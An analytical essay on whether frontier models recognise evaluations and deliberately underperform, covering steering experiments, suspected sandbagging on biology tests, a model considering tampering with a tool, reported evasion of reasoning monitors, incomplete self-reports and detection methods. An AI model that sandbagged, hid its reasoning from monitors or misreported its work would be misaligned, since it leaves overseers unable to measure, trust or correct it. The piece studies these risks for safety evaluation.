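Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what a model does. Anthropic studied this by altering the network's internal activity while it ran, a method called steering, to suppress the idea of being in a test. The table gives the largest effect Pan reports for each model.

| Model | Misaligned behaviour without steering | Misaligned behaviour with awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|
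| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8% | 17.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.5% | 3.2% |

The rate more than doubled for Opus 4.6 but rose by less than one percentage point for the other two. For Opus 4.7, the increase was largest in a test of unprompted deception, where some steered runs included invented data and a fake software flaw. The rate of deception stayed below 2%.

These figures may understate the effect, because steering does not remove all recognition. In one highly unrealistic setting, it reduced Opus 4.6's silent awareness only from 98% to 62%. Pan finds silent awareness more concerning than the small rise in spoken awareness, and notes that Anthropic did not publish the level of silent awareness for Opus 4.7.

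The steering results come from tests of propensity, where a model that recognises the test may behave better than usual. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* distinguishes these from tests of capability, where the concern is that the model may perform worse. DeepMind's eleven tasks are capability tests. Anthropic's results make it more plausible that a model could recognise such tests without saying so, but they don't measure how often any model fails them on purpose. A similar steering experiment on the eleven tasks would be more informative. If Gemini's score rose when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested, some of its earlier failures would probably have been deliberate.

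### Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra

Argon, Google's newest model, recognises tests much more often than its predecessors, according to thezvi's reading of its safety report. The evidence on how much this affects its results is mixed. In a passage the blog quotes, Argon considers tampering with a programming tool but decides not to because it would "become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper".

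That reasoning would be welcome in a real deployment because it prevents the tampering. But in a test of whether Argon *can* tamper with the tool, it would make Argon fail even though it had thought of the method and might have succeeded. Here the tester can see the motive in the written reasoning. If Argon had not written it down, the tester would have seen only that Argon did nothing.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, is better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. Developers rely heavily on that reasoning to tell deliberate failures from genuine ones.

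On OpenAI's biological tests, the new model did slightly worse than its predecessor at one level of difficulty and slightly better at a harder one. thezvi suspects sandbagging, noting that one outside tester, Sequitur Research, found large improvements where OpenAI's own results showed little progress. thezvi also sees hints of it in two other outside evaluations.

The suspicion is reasonable but far from established. Another tester, SecureBio, found both gains and losses, and two experts thought the model was weak at devising threats. Different tests measure different skills, and a small drop can happen by chance. OpenAI also changed how the model refuses high-risk requests, which might have affected some answers. To separate these explanations, OpenAI would need to show that scores fall when the model recognises a test and recover when it doesn't.

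### No known sandbagging on the eleven tasks

Nobody has publicly reported a Gemini model deliberately failing DeepMind's situational awareness tasks. The nearest case is the transcript in which Gemini 3 Pro suspected its calculator was broken and chose not to repair it, but it was trying to satisfy a later check, not to look less capable.

The models' successes are better evidence against deliberate failure than the lack of reports. A model that wanted to hide its situational awareness would probably not restore its own disabled tool in 42% of attempts, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did, or change how often oversight takes place in nearly every attempt, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Either model might have held back on other tasks, but it is hard to see why a schemer would hide its ability to notice a slow reply and reveal that it can reduce its own oversight.

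The 50 attempts per task are also evidence against occasional sandbagging. Suppose a model recognises the test in 78% of attempts and holds back, but tries in the rest and succeeds 80% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails all 50 is about one in 16,000. However, the attempts share the same files and assignment, so a clue that reveals the test in one attempt may reveal it in all of them. A cautious schemer might also fail on purpose unless it is confident that nobody is testing it.

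For later models, the lack of reports is less reassuring, because testers can miss a lot. As thezvi points out, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, and Anthropic noticed only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. That fault in the testing setup should have been easier to find than a model quietly declining to open a file.

### Too weak to sandbag

Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report argued that Claude Opus 4 was too unreliable to recognise its tests consistently and adjust its behaviour without leaving a trace. A similar argument is plausible for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which often failed to form a credible strategy even in an ordinary assignment. Evidence of such unreliability has to come from outside the situational awareness tests, for example from people's experience of using the model. Otherwise the argument is circular, because failures on those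 tests show that the model is weak only if they are genuine.

Sandbagging on these tasks may also take less skill than the argument assumes. Once a model has recognised the token task as a test, it can fail on purpose just by leaving a setting alone, as many honest models do. Sabotaging software is harder because the model has to do something complicated and hide it.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models have limited ability to reason without writing their thoughts down and limited ability to act on their own. A separate section considers whether sandbagging could make these abilities look weaker than they are. Developers could no longer simply assume that Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra were too weak to fail on purpose, because these models recognise tests more often and can sometimes evade monitoring of their reasoning.

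### Training a model to try

Fine-tuning can make it harder for a model to hold back, because it rewards the model's best performance. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb* describes a study of this problem by researchers from MATS, Redwood Research, the University of Oxford and Anthropic. The study concerns work that looks adequate but is deliberately below the model's ability, in areas where people can't reliably judge the quality.

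DeepMind's tasks have an advantage here because a program can check whether the model changed the setting. But such training reveals the answer, so honest models would improve too, and a higher score would not show that the model had been holding back.

Testers could reduce this problem by training on a few kinds of limit and testing on others. If the score on the untrained kinds jumped after a handful of examples, that would suggest the model already had the ability, whereas a slow rise would look more like learning. If the score stayed near zero on every untrained kind, it would be less likely that the model was holding back. The scaffold DeepMind used for Gemini 2.5 Pro may help a model that is trying to succeed, but it doesn't give a model that is failing on purpose any reason to try.

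### More realistic tests

A model cannot deliberately fail a test that it mistakes for real work. According to Kumari, Anthropic now builds some tests from records of real internal work and runs them on realistic systems. Pan suspects that real tools and code explain why Mythos Preview showed less silent awareness than Opus 4.6.

But realism can also make the tested fact harder to notice. Anthropic tried to make the scenarios in Petri, its automated testing tool, more realistic. Most models misbehaved about as often as before, but several took less initiative, probably because the opportunities for misbehaviour now came later and among more routine material, so some models missed or ignored them.

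For a situational awareness task, this could cancel out the benefit. Suppose realism cuts the chance that an able model holds back from 50% to 10%, but raises its chance of missing the limit from 20% to 60%. An able model would then fail 64% of the time, compared with 60% before, and the likelihood ratio would fall from about 1.6 to 1.5. The failures would at least be better evidence about deployment, where the important facts are also mixed in with routine material.

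### Looking inside the model, and at its real work

Internal checks could reveal that a model noticed a limit it never mentioned. Anthropic has several methods for checking its Claude models this way, but Pan reports that their results sometimes disagree. In one case, a method that describes the network's activity in words indicated that Mythos Preview was thinking about how someone would grade it, while another found no sign of this. A third gave noisy results that matched the first only weakly. These methods can therefore expose a suspicious failure but can't yet show that a failure was genuine.

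Argon's written reasoning is readable by default, so it remains useful. Asking a model afterwards what stopped it is less reliable, at least for GPT-6.2 Astra, which is more likely than its predecessor to omit known obstacles from its reports.

Anthropic intends to keep lines of argument that do not depend on realistic tests, such as monitoring models in deployment. Monitoring is mainly a form of control, but records of real work could also help check capability scores. If Gemini often found and changed hidden limits for customers after failing to do so in tests, the test scores would be too low. If it missed the same kinds of limit in both settings, deliberate failure would be less likely, provided that the model didn't suspect that the real work was a test. Mythos Preview rarely suspected this, but Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra would need to be checked for such suspicion too.
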